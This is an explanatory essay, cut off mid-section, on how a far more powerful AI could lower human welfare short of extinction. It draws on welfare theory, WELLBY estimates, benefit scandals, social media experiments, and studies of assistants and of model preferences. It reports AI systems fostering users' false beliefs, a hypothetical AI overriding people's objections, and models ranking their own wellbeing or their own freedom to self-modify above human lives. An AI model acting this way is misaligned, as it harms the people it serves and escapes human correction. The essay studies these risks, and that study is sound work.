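# How much a far more powerful AI could harm human welfare without intending extermination

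## What counts as harm to human welfare by a more powerful AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The best-known worry is that it might end the human species, but people could also survive and be worse off because of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes both extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction" of what intelligent life could otherwise have become. A wide range of outcomes are less severe than that but worse than an ordinary bad policy, with an AI making decisions that people disagree with and cannot reverse. How much welfare could fall in these outcomes depends on what counts as a loss and what the outcome is compared with.

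Suppose a country puts a superintelligence in charge of its economy. Ten years later, output has doubled, the hospitals are better and hardly anyone is poor. The AI has also closed several hundred fishing and farming towns and moved the inhabitants to cities, because they do better there by its own standard. Most of them objected beforehand, and the AI understood their arguments but went ahead anyway. Nobody died, and some of those who moved say they are happier than before, but others say the life they cared about is gone. It is unclear whether the AI has harmed the people it moved, and even less clear how much.

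### Motives

An AI might close the towns because it wants the inhabitants to suffer. It might also be indifferent to them and close the towns because it wants the coast for power stations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares this second case to people cutting down a rainforest, who destroy the animals' home without bearing them any ill will.

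A mistaken goal would cause the same harm. If the builders told the AI to raise measured income, they gave it a proxy, an objective that only approximates what people want, and fishing villages have low measured incomes. The builders would be as dismayed as the villagers. Mathematicians have proved theorems about how far a proxy can lead a capable optimiser astray.

A value disagreement, in which the AI and the people affected know the same facts but rank the outcomes differently, is harder to call an error. The AI may care about the villagers and judge that ten more years of healthy life outweigh the loss of their community, while the villagers judge the opposite. More information would not settle the disagreement, which resembles the old debate about paternalism.

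An AI could empty a town out of malice, indifference, a mistaken goal or sincere disagreement about what is good for people, and the result would look the same to an observer. The motive still matters for forecasting how bad things could get. A malicious AI searches for the worst outcome it can reach, while an indifferent one affects people only as a side effect of its other projects. A mistaken goal usually still includes something people want, because the builders put it there, and an AI that sincerely disagrees is at least trying to do people good. These are only tendencies, because the harm also depends on how much the AI controls. An indifferent system that controlled the whole economy could do far more damage than a malicious one that controlled a thermostat.

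### Theories of welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have three main accounts of what welfare consists of, and these have different implications for the villagers.

On the experience theory, often called hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. Moving a fisherman to the city harms him only if the rest of his life feels worse there than it would have at home. He can grieve for a year and still gain overall if he is then happier for thirty years than he would have been at home. Overriding his choice harms him only through the humiliation or anger it causes, and only while those feelings last.

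On the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. The fisherman wanted to stay, so moving him harms him in one respect even if his days are pleasant. On the simplest version of the theory, a person can be harmed without ever finding out, as when an AI secretly alters the count of a ballot he cared about. Many defenders of the theory count only the desires a person would have if he were well informed, because desires often rest on mistakes. The AI might then excuse moving the fisherman on the grounds that he would change his mind after a month in the city. That excuse fails in a true value disagreement, where he already knows everything relevant and still wants to stay.

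The third account defines welfare as a list of objective goods, typically including health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, that make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. If autonomy is on the list, overriding a person's choice is a loss, and the size of the loss depends on how much autonomy counts relative to the other goods. An AI could have the right list, in which case the villagers would be wrong about what is good for them. Someone who accepts this theory therefore cannot treat the villagers' objection as proof of harm.

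The accounts differ most, in a way no measurement could resolve, on Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, which gives its user a convincing and delightful illusion for life. If an AI put everybody into such machines, the outcome would be near the best possible on the experience theory. On the desire theory, the AI would have greatly harmed everyone who wanted real friends and real work, and the same is true on most lists of objective goods.

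In more ordinary cases, some evidence suggests that losing choice lowers people's welfare on any of the theories. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares national averages of these ratings across 155 countries from 2005 to 2025, holding constant income, health, social support, generosity and perceived corruption. A country where everyone is satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their life would average about 1.5 points higher than one where nobody is. A fall of ten percentage points in the share who are satisfied therefore goes with a fall of about 0.15 points in the average rating. The 1.5-point difference shrinks to about 0.7 when people's reported emotions are also held constant, and the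 researchers infer that freedom improves ratings largely through positive emotions such as enjoyment. Even a strict hedonist therefore has a reason to count a loss of choice as a harm.

The figure is a correlation, and Helliwell and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it. Also, the people in the data who lack freedom mostly lack it under human governments. No country in the data has had a ruler that took away people's choices but ran everything else superbly, which is the case considered here.

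### Four reference values

A loss is always a loss against something. Marklund and colleagues set out four candidates in the formal language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect reward. A designer has preferences over the whole course of events. A reward function r gives a number to each state of the world, and the value of a course of events is the sum

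r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer is uncertain about how the world works and also about how to write her own preferences down, so each reference value is an average over everything she is unsure of.

Best-case value is what a person would get from an AI that perfectly understood her preferences and how the world works, and chose the best possible course of action. Most theoretical work measures how far an AI falls short of this value. But an AI can fall well short of it and still leave everyone better off than before, so a theorem about the shortfall doesn't show whether the AI has improved people's lives or caused a disaster.

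Worst-case value is what a person would get from an equally knowledgeable AI that chose the worst course of action. Marklund and colleagues reject this as a benchmark because it describes an AI that aims to do harm, whereas people usually fear one that pursues some other goal and causes destruction as a by-product. Felling a forest is a catastrophe for the animals in it, but arguably still much better for them than deliberate torture. If one sets zero at the worst torments a superintelligence could devise, a world that has lost everything people value may still get a middling score.

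Baseline value is the value people would get if the AI were never deployed. An AI that leaves people with less than this has made things worse. The baseline is projected forward from the day before deployment, because people would have gone on improving their lives without the AI. In the country with the closed towns, we can conclude little from the doubling of output until we know how much output would have changed without the AI.

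An outcome can fall below the baseline without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To grade the damage, Marklund and colleagues introduce a second, lower point called orthogonal value, which is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. The present world suits people very well, partly because they have spent millennia rearranging it and partly because they evolved in it. For example, they need oxygen, and the air contains it. The orthogonal world has none of this fit. Formally, it is a random course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

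With B for baseline value, O for orthogonal value and V for the value the AI brings, performance is η-catastrophic (η is the Greek letter eta, and runs from 0 to 1) when

V ≤ η·O + (1 − η)·B.

This rearranges to V ≤ B − η·(B − O), so η is the share of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value that the AI has covered. More loosely, it is the share of the world's fitness for people that the AI has undone. That share is tiny in the vase example, and at η = 1 none of that fitness is left.

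In the paper's toy example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Two cells are chosen at random, one that the designer wants to be near and one that she wants to avoid. The reward rises towards the first and falls towards the second. The position starts fairly close to the good cell because people have already been at work. Without an AI, it moves a step closer with probability 0.8 each turn. With γ at 0.9, baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from the further progress people can expect to make. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a course that ignores both cells is as likely to pass near the bad one as the good one.

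On these figures, an AI that brought 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic. An AI that froze things as they were would bring 4.1 and so be about 0.47-catastrophic, without having destroyed anything. The exact proportion depends on the parameters chosen, but in general an AI that kept everyone exactly as comfortable as they are today, forever, would take away all the progress people would have made.

Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks, to show that orthogonal value is a catastrophe in an ordinary sense, something a board of abstract cells does not do. A player has spent a long time building a city. The designer has an ideal city in mind and also one that she loathes, in which every building is shaped like a giant spider. A twelve-symbol program can fill a world of a billion cells with random blocks, and another short program can fill it with air.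 Neither world contains a city or spider buildings. A program that produced parks or spider buildings would need to describe them, which presumably takes more than twelve symbols. Orthogonal value is therefore terrible compared with the city but still far better than the worst case.

This part of the argument is informal, and Marklund and colleagues concede that one could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. They regard such languages as pathological, which seems fair. They initially used a different lower point, the value that a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would bring, but dropped it because it makes the definition depend on what such an agent would do. A definition should not assume an answer to whether an indifferent superintelligence would reduce the world to orthogonal value, because that is the question it is meant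 to help investigate.

Three features of the scale matter when applying it to human welfare. First, it mixes probability with severity. A design with a one-in-ten chance of bringing orthogonal value, and otherwise the baseline, is 0.1-catastrophic, the same as one certain to destroy a tenth of the difference between the two. Second, the scale stops at 1, so it does not distinguish among outcomes worse than orthogonal value, which include extreme suffering. Third, it uses the designer's preferences. If a ministry built the AI and wanted the towns closed, closing them counts as no harm on this scale, whatever the villagers feel. A measure of human welfare has to replace the designer's reward with some sum over everybody.

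### A sum in WELLBYs

One such sum uses the WELLBY, one point on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. A policy that raises the life satisfaction of a thousand people by half a point for two years yields 1,000 WELLBYs.

Measuring the welfare lost when people die also requires a neutral point, the level of welfare at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living. A year lived at a welfare level of 6 is worth 6 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 and 4 if it is 2. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by the wellbeing they produce, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public policy, the Green Book, cites a survey that put the neutral point at 2.

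Nobody has a very good argument for any particular neutral point, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains why. If the neutral point were 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. The midpoint of 5 has some logic, since a person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has zero satisfaction, but it would imply that prolonging the life of anyone below 5 is a harm. In the country averages that Helliwell and colleagues publish for 2023 to 2025, 46 of 147 countries fall below 5, including India, and very few people would accept that the average life in India is worse than no life. Any value between 0 and 5 looks ad hoc, though a neutral point of 2 would leave only one national average below neutral.

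Current figures for population and average happiness are easy to find. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, about one per cent less. The Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* gives an average happiness of 5.3 in 2024 when countries are weighted by population. The figure of 5.5 that also appears is an unweighted average, which counts Iceland as much as India.

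As a crude stand-in for baseline value, the reference point is a world of 8.3 billion people whose average life satisfaction stays at 5.3. Compared with that world, extinction would remove 44.0 billion WELLBYs a year if the neutral point is 0, 27.4 billion if it is 2, and only 2.5 billion if it is 5. The table compares these losses with those from several non-lethal falls in average life satisfaction.

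| World average falls to | Loss per year (billion WELLBYs) | As a multiple of extinction, neutral point 0 | Neutral point 2 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 1.28 | 33.4 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 14.3 |

A fall to 4 would put the whole world about where Sri Lanka and Ethiopia are now. Falls of that size are rare. Eight of the 136 countries that Helliwell and colleagues could follow from 2006–2010 to 2023–2025 lost more than a point, most of them in or near zones of major conflict.

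The row for 1.28 matches Afghanistan's average score in 2022. *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history* (Pereira, 2025) describes a study by Levi Stutzman and colleagues at the University of Toronto, which used face-to-face interviews from before, during and after the American withdrawal. The Afghan average fell from 2.69 in 2018 to 1.28 in 2022, the lowest score from more than 170 countries since 1946. Two in three Afghans answered 0 or 1. On average, Afghans expected to be at 1.02 in five years, whereas people elsewhere generally expect their lives to improve. The latest three-year figure from Helliwell and colleagues is 1.45 for Afghanistan as a whole and 1.26 for Afghan women.

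So Afghans as a nation lived in 2022 at a level that the Treasury's neutral point of 2 would rank below not living. Either a world where everyone lived like that would be worse than a world with nobody in it, or 2 is too high a neutral point. We cannot tell which from the survey, because its interviewers asked people how good their lives were, not whether they would rather not be alive.

The multiples in the table can also be read on the scale from baseline to orthogonal value. If the state of the world had nothing to do with human needs, including the need for oxygen, there would almost certainly be no people in it. Orthogonal value in WELLBYs would then be extinction, and the multiples would be values of η for a single year. This reading goes beyond anything Marklund and colleagues claim. It makes a fall to 4 about 0.25-catastrophic or 0.39-catastrophic, depending on the neutral point.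 A multiple above 1 is a greater loss than extinction, which the scale does not cover.

### What the sum leaves out

This calculation covers one year. Extinction causes the same loss again in every later year in which people would have lived, while a fall to 4 might be temporary. A ten-year slump at that level loses 108 billion WELLBYs, which extinction overtakes in the third year if the neutral point is 0 and in the fourth if it is 2. If an AI made the fall permanent, the losses would keep adding up. The yearly loss also depends on the number of people. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, when a fall to 4 would lose 13.4 billion WELLBYs a year. People disagree about whether those who never come to exist have lost anything. Anyone who thinks they haven't will count only the people alive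 at the time, which brings the loss from extinction closer to the loss from the deaths alone.

An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The world average falls to 4 if everyone drops by 1.3 points, or if about 2.7 billion people fall from 5.3 to the Afghan level of 2022 and everyone else stays at the same level. Both losses come to 10.8 billion WELLBYs. Most people would think the second case much worse, and anyone who agrees has to give extra weight to losses at the bottom of the scale, which the plain sum does not do. The same problem affects the villagers on a smaller scale, since a modest gain for tens of millions of people in the cities can outweigh whatever happened to them.

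Adding up WELLBYs requires assuming that one person's 6 means the same as another's and that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Comparing the result with extinction also requires knowing the neutral point. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot study of these questions, on which there had been little evidence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) later combined experiments on how people use such scales with a recalculation of more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. It found that the steps people use are only slightly uneven. Unevenness that slight almost never reverses the direction of an effect, but it makes the relative size of two effects unreliable.

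We can safely say that a fall from 5.3 to 4 is a loss. If everyone stood at 1 and the neutral point were 2, we could also safely say that this was worse than extinction, because the claim requires only that 1 is below 2. The multiples in the table, such as 0.39 or 1.30, are much less reliable because they depend on the steps of the scale being equal.

The estimate also has more ordinary weaknesses. The Gallup poll starts at age 15, so the sum assigns young children the answers of older people. The world average uses old figures for some of the places where life is probably hardest, including Sudan (2014) and Syria (2015). Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents, particularly those with little education, use only a few points on the scale, such as the lowest, middle and highest. If part of the Afghan sample did this, some people who answered zero would have answered one or two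 had they used the full scale. The Toronto researchers also warn that people in different countries may understand life satisfaction differently, and that their result does not necessarily mean that Afghans had the lowest wellbeing of all time.

A ladder score is also a person's own judgment of his life, so it does not fit any theory of welfare perfectly. A hedonist would rather measure feelings. Someone who believes in objective goods thinks a contented person can be badly off, and a person who did not know he was in the experience machine might well answer 9. Superintelligence would make this a practical problem, because a system that shapes what people read and hope for could raise their scores without changing their lives. It could also teach the villagers to say that they had never liked fishing much, so the ladder score, like measured income, would be only a proxy for welfare.

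## What losses have automated decisions already caused?

Automated systems weaker than a superintelligence already help decide who owes the state money, what people read and what they write to their partners. We judge the losses against the life the same people would have had without the system, which is the closest practical equivalent to baseline value. Randomised experiments can measure this directly, but for government schemes we have to piece it together from inquiries. For the preferences of AI models, there is no loss to measure yet, so we can only compare how the models rank outcomes with how people rank them.

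### Two benefit scandals

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. It covered payments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, the country's financial regulator, summarised the later public inquiry. Using a method called "income averaging", the system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits. If the two didn't match, the person could receive a debt notice.

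Suppose a student earns A$26,000 working from July to December, then studies from January to June with a benefit as her only income. While on the benefit, she truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been working the whole time she was on the benefit, and the system bills her. The inquiry's expert on the method explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time jobs, and students are especially badly affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

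Counts of Robodebt's victims differ. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The government that later set up the inquiry, a political opponent of the one that ran the scheme, refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. These figures don't measure the fear of debt collectors that victims described. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

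The software only calculated an average. Officials treated the result as evidence of a debt, and they kept doing so after tribunals had rejected averaging in many individual cases. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for almost three more years. Witnesses said officials ignored advice about whether it was legal. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method got into a government programme. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest".

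The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected fewer people, but they lost much more. From 2012, the Tax Authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or had not paid their full share of the childcare costs. It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and regarded dual nationality as suspicious, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, and NL Times later wrote that it reportedly flagged a disproportionate number of families with dual nationality.

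*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a parliamentary committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, as quoted by AP. According to Reuters' (2021) summary of the report, about 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each, which led to unemployment, bankruptcy or divorce. Later estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. Authorities took hundreds of children from their parents as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

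That last article covers a second inquiry into how the scandal happened, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024). It found mostly human causes. Parliament had passed stricter fraud laws, which led agencies to harshly punish innocent mistakes. Digitisation and budget cuts left less help for people who struggled with the forms.

Better software would have helped the Australians more than the Dutch. If Robodebt had used true fortnightly incomes, most of the false debts would presumably not have arisen. In the Netherlands, a perfect algorithm would have found every parent who made a mistake on a form, and the authority would then have ruined all of them. The Dutch penalty was a value judgment about how much a family should suffer for an error, and better information does not correct such judgments.

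### Social media

Social media feeds are a milder and much more widespread case. They rank posts largely by how likely a user is to click, comment or keep scrolling, which is a proxy for what the user wants from the service. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment, which suggests that at least some of them had been using it more than they wanted.

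A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27 per cent for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

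Six weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Life satisfaction in national surveys usually has a standard deviation of around two points on a 0 to 10 scale, so the Facebook effect would be equivalent to about a tenth of a point. A fall in the world average from 5.3 to 4 would be more than ten times as large. This conversion is rough because feeling anxious less often is not the same as being more satisfied with life.

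The experiment may understate the loss because it mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, many of which also compete for attention. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiment also removed individuals from a network that everyone else was still using, and people might be better or worse off than that if the network didn't exist. Deactivation left Messenger and WhatsApp available but removed everything on the platform itself, including friends' posts and news, so the result can't be attributed to the ranking system alone. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

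The average effect of an imperfect proxy is therefore small here, at least for people who can leave. But some groups of users may lose more than the average. In exploratory analyses, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. A small loss under a weak optimiser also doesn't show that a stronger one would do little damage. The theorems on over-optimisation address that question.

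### AI assistants

An AI assistant can tell people what to believe and write their messages for them, whereas a feed chooses what they see. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

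The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another copy of Claude graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three counts. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government was spying on him, judge whether someone's partner was a bad person, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which he then sent word for word.

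Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be about 76,000. The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

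The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgment, but they could have found one only if the user had noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

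In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had already taken on false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where the signs of harm often included regret. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't think he has been misled, so he has no reason to rate the conversation badly. In such cases, approval is a poor guide to welfare, both on the desire theory and on a list of objective goods that includes knowledge.

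This matters because developers often train AI with a preference model, a system that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Choosing more selectively did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

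The study has no control group, so it can't show how much difference Claude made. A man who thinks his neighbours are stalking him might have found someone on an internet forum to agree with him anyway. The study also covers only one company's product and examines each conversation separately, so it would miss a person who gradually handed over more decisions across several months. The automatic grading is fairly coarse. More than 95 per cent of grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The rates therefore give an order of magnitude for visible cases and don't estimate lost welfare.

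### What models prefer

In all the cases so far, a system gave people something they hadn't chosen or would come to regret. Value disagreement is harder to observe, because one first has to find out what the system prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

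P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's choices were random or went round in circles, no set of scores would fit well. The fit improved as models got larger, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular.

Scores of this kind imply exchange rates. For each good, such as lives in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of units. If two countries have the same a, and b is higher by 2.3 times a in the first, then one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the implied rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Its choices also implied a higher value for its own wellbeing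 than for that of a middle-class American. The model may still answer no when someone asks it directly whether it values one country's people over another's.

The shape of the curve may matter more than the nationalities. On a logarithmic curve, saving ten lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving ten million instead of one million. In a plain sum of welfare, like the WELLBY totals, the second difference is a million times as large. A ruler who really valued lives this way would neglect large disasters. Part of the effect may come from the method, and people are also insensitive to large numbers in surveys.

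These results don't show how far the models are from people, because Mazeika and colleagues compared them with politicians and citizens' assembly members simulated by language models. More direct comparisons exist for narrower questions. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites Goli and Singh (2024), who compared people's and models' choices between sooner and later rewards and found the models less patient.

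One objection to the exchange rates is that they change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the monetary value placed on a human life nearly doubled from one setting to another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

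Rewording had much less effect than changing the task. In a related test of one model's country preferences, changing the task significantly shifted 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. A factor of 2.47 also wouldn't turn a ten-to-one preference into an even one, although the rates for a tenth of the pairs varied by a factor of about 22 or more. So these models do seem fairly consistent about which outcomes are terrible, but their finer trade-offs between lives depend on the task. That is not very reassuring, because a system whose exchange rates change from one task to another would still make trade-offs people disagree with, and they would be harder to predict.

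Another objection is that the preferences may not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. In 51.2 per cent of decided cases, judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the outcome the model had ranked high. That rate is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, so the tasks left room for more effort.

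This is good evidence that current models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly, but weaker evidence about an AI whose job is to make decisions. A system that allocates hospital beds or closes towns doesn't have to work harder to act on its ranking, because its task is to choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice reflected their preferences, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

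### The Great Leap Forward

None of these systems controlled a country's food, so the closest parallel for the scale of harm such control makes possible comes from human decisions. In 1958, the Chinese leadership under Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly. Local officials, under pressure to show success, reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took its share of grain based on those reports and kept exporting some of it, while the campaign moved farm workers into projects such as backyard steelmaking. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million or more, in a population of roughly 650 million.

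Mass death was not the goal of the policy. The reported harvest was a proxy, and it became less accurate the harder the leadership pushed to raise it. But not everything was an honest mistake. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao removed him from office and the campaign intensified. Some people died from beatings and other punishments. Historians disagree about how much the leadership knew and when. If a ruler continues a policy despite reports of starvation, at some point he is making a trade-off, whatever he originally intended.

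### From these cases to a superintelligence

These cases can't be used to estimate how often automated decisions do harm, because they are well known only because they went wrong. Systems that work properly, such as a tax system that sends out correct refunds, rarely lead to public inquiries.

A superintelligence would also avoid many of these mistakes. It would know that a student can earn a year's income in six months, and it would probably not believe in a harvest that satellite pictures showed didn't exist. Much of Robodebt and perhaps most of the famine depended on errors like these. But the Dutch penalties didn't, and harm from a settled preference for some lives over others wouldn't either. Competence could make those harms worse, since a capable system would apply its judgment more widely and leave people fewer obvious errors to challenge, like the wrong numbers that Robodebt's victims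 could see.

The greatest difference between these systems and a far more powerful AI is that people could eventually stop all of them. In 2019, Australia's Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced the debts calculated by income averaging to zero, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, after pledging at least €30,000 to each affected family, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Facebook users can close their accounts, and even the Chinese leadership abandoned the worst of its policies within a few years.

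Correction came late and was incomplete. It couldn't bring back the dead or give children back the years they spent away from home. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme for Robodebt would be too complex to set up, so she recommended higher welfare payments instead. But correction did stop the losses from growing, because a court, a parliament or a rival politician had the power to overrule the people in charge and some reason to listen to the victims. If no one could overrule a superintelligence, a harmful policy could continue for as long as the AI preferred it.

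We therefore can't treat these losses as an upper limit. On the estimates above, the famine killed between 2 and 7 per cent of China's population, under rulers who still needed peasants to grow the next harvest. An AI that could run farms without peasants wouldn't have even that reason to change its policies.

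## Can a small difference in values cause a large loss?

An AI with that much control might share nearly all of people's values and differ on a single point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks people could still lose almost everything. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he claimed that unless a goal system inherits human morality reliably and in detail, the future it shapes "will contain almost nothing of worth". *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) recounts his example of boredom, in which an AI that wanted everything people want except variety might find the best moment a person can have and repeat it forever.

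Researchers have since proved versions of this claim. The implications for human welfare depend mostly on what counts as a small difference in values and on how hard the AI searches for the outcome it ranks highest. The theorems measure the loss from different reference points, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an AI whose goal omits some of what people care about. People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. A resource constraint limits how much of these attributes there can be at once. The designer can't list all L attributes, so they give the AI a proxy for U that depends on only some of them. The AI gradually changes the world, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible. The reference point is the state of the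 world before the AI starts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and U is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than wellbeing, so the proxy includes only those two. When they simulated this, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

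The best possible site has 5 of each attribute, for a total utility of 20. Suppose the site starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and wellbeing, for a utility of 18. If no attribute can fall below 0, an AI that maximises the proxy, revenue plus engagement, ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or wellbeing. The proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, while utility falls from 18 to 14.1, a loss of about a fifth.

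In the general case, Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state under such a proxy, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If diversity were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the attention this frees to raise revenue, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This holds however much people care about diversity, because the proxy contains no information about it.

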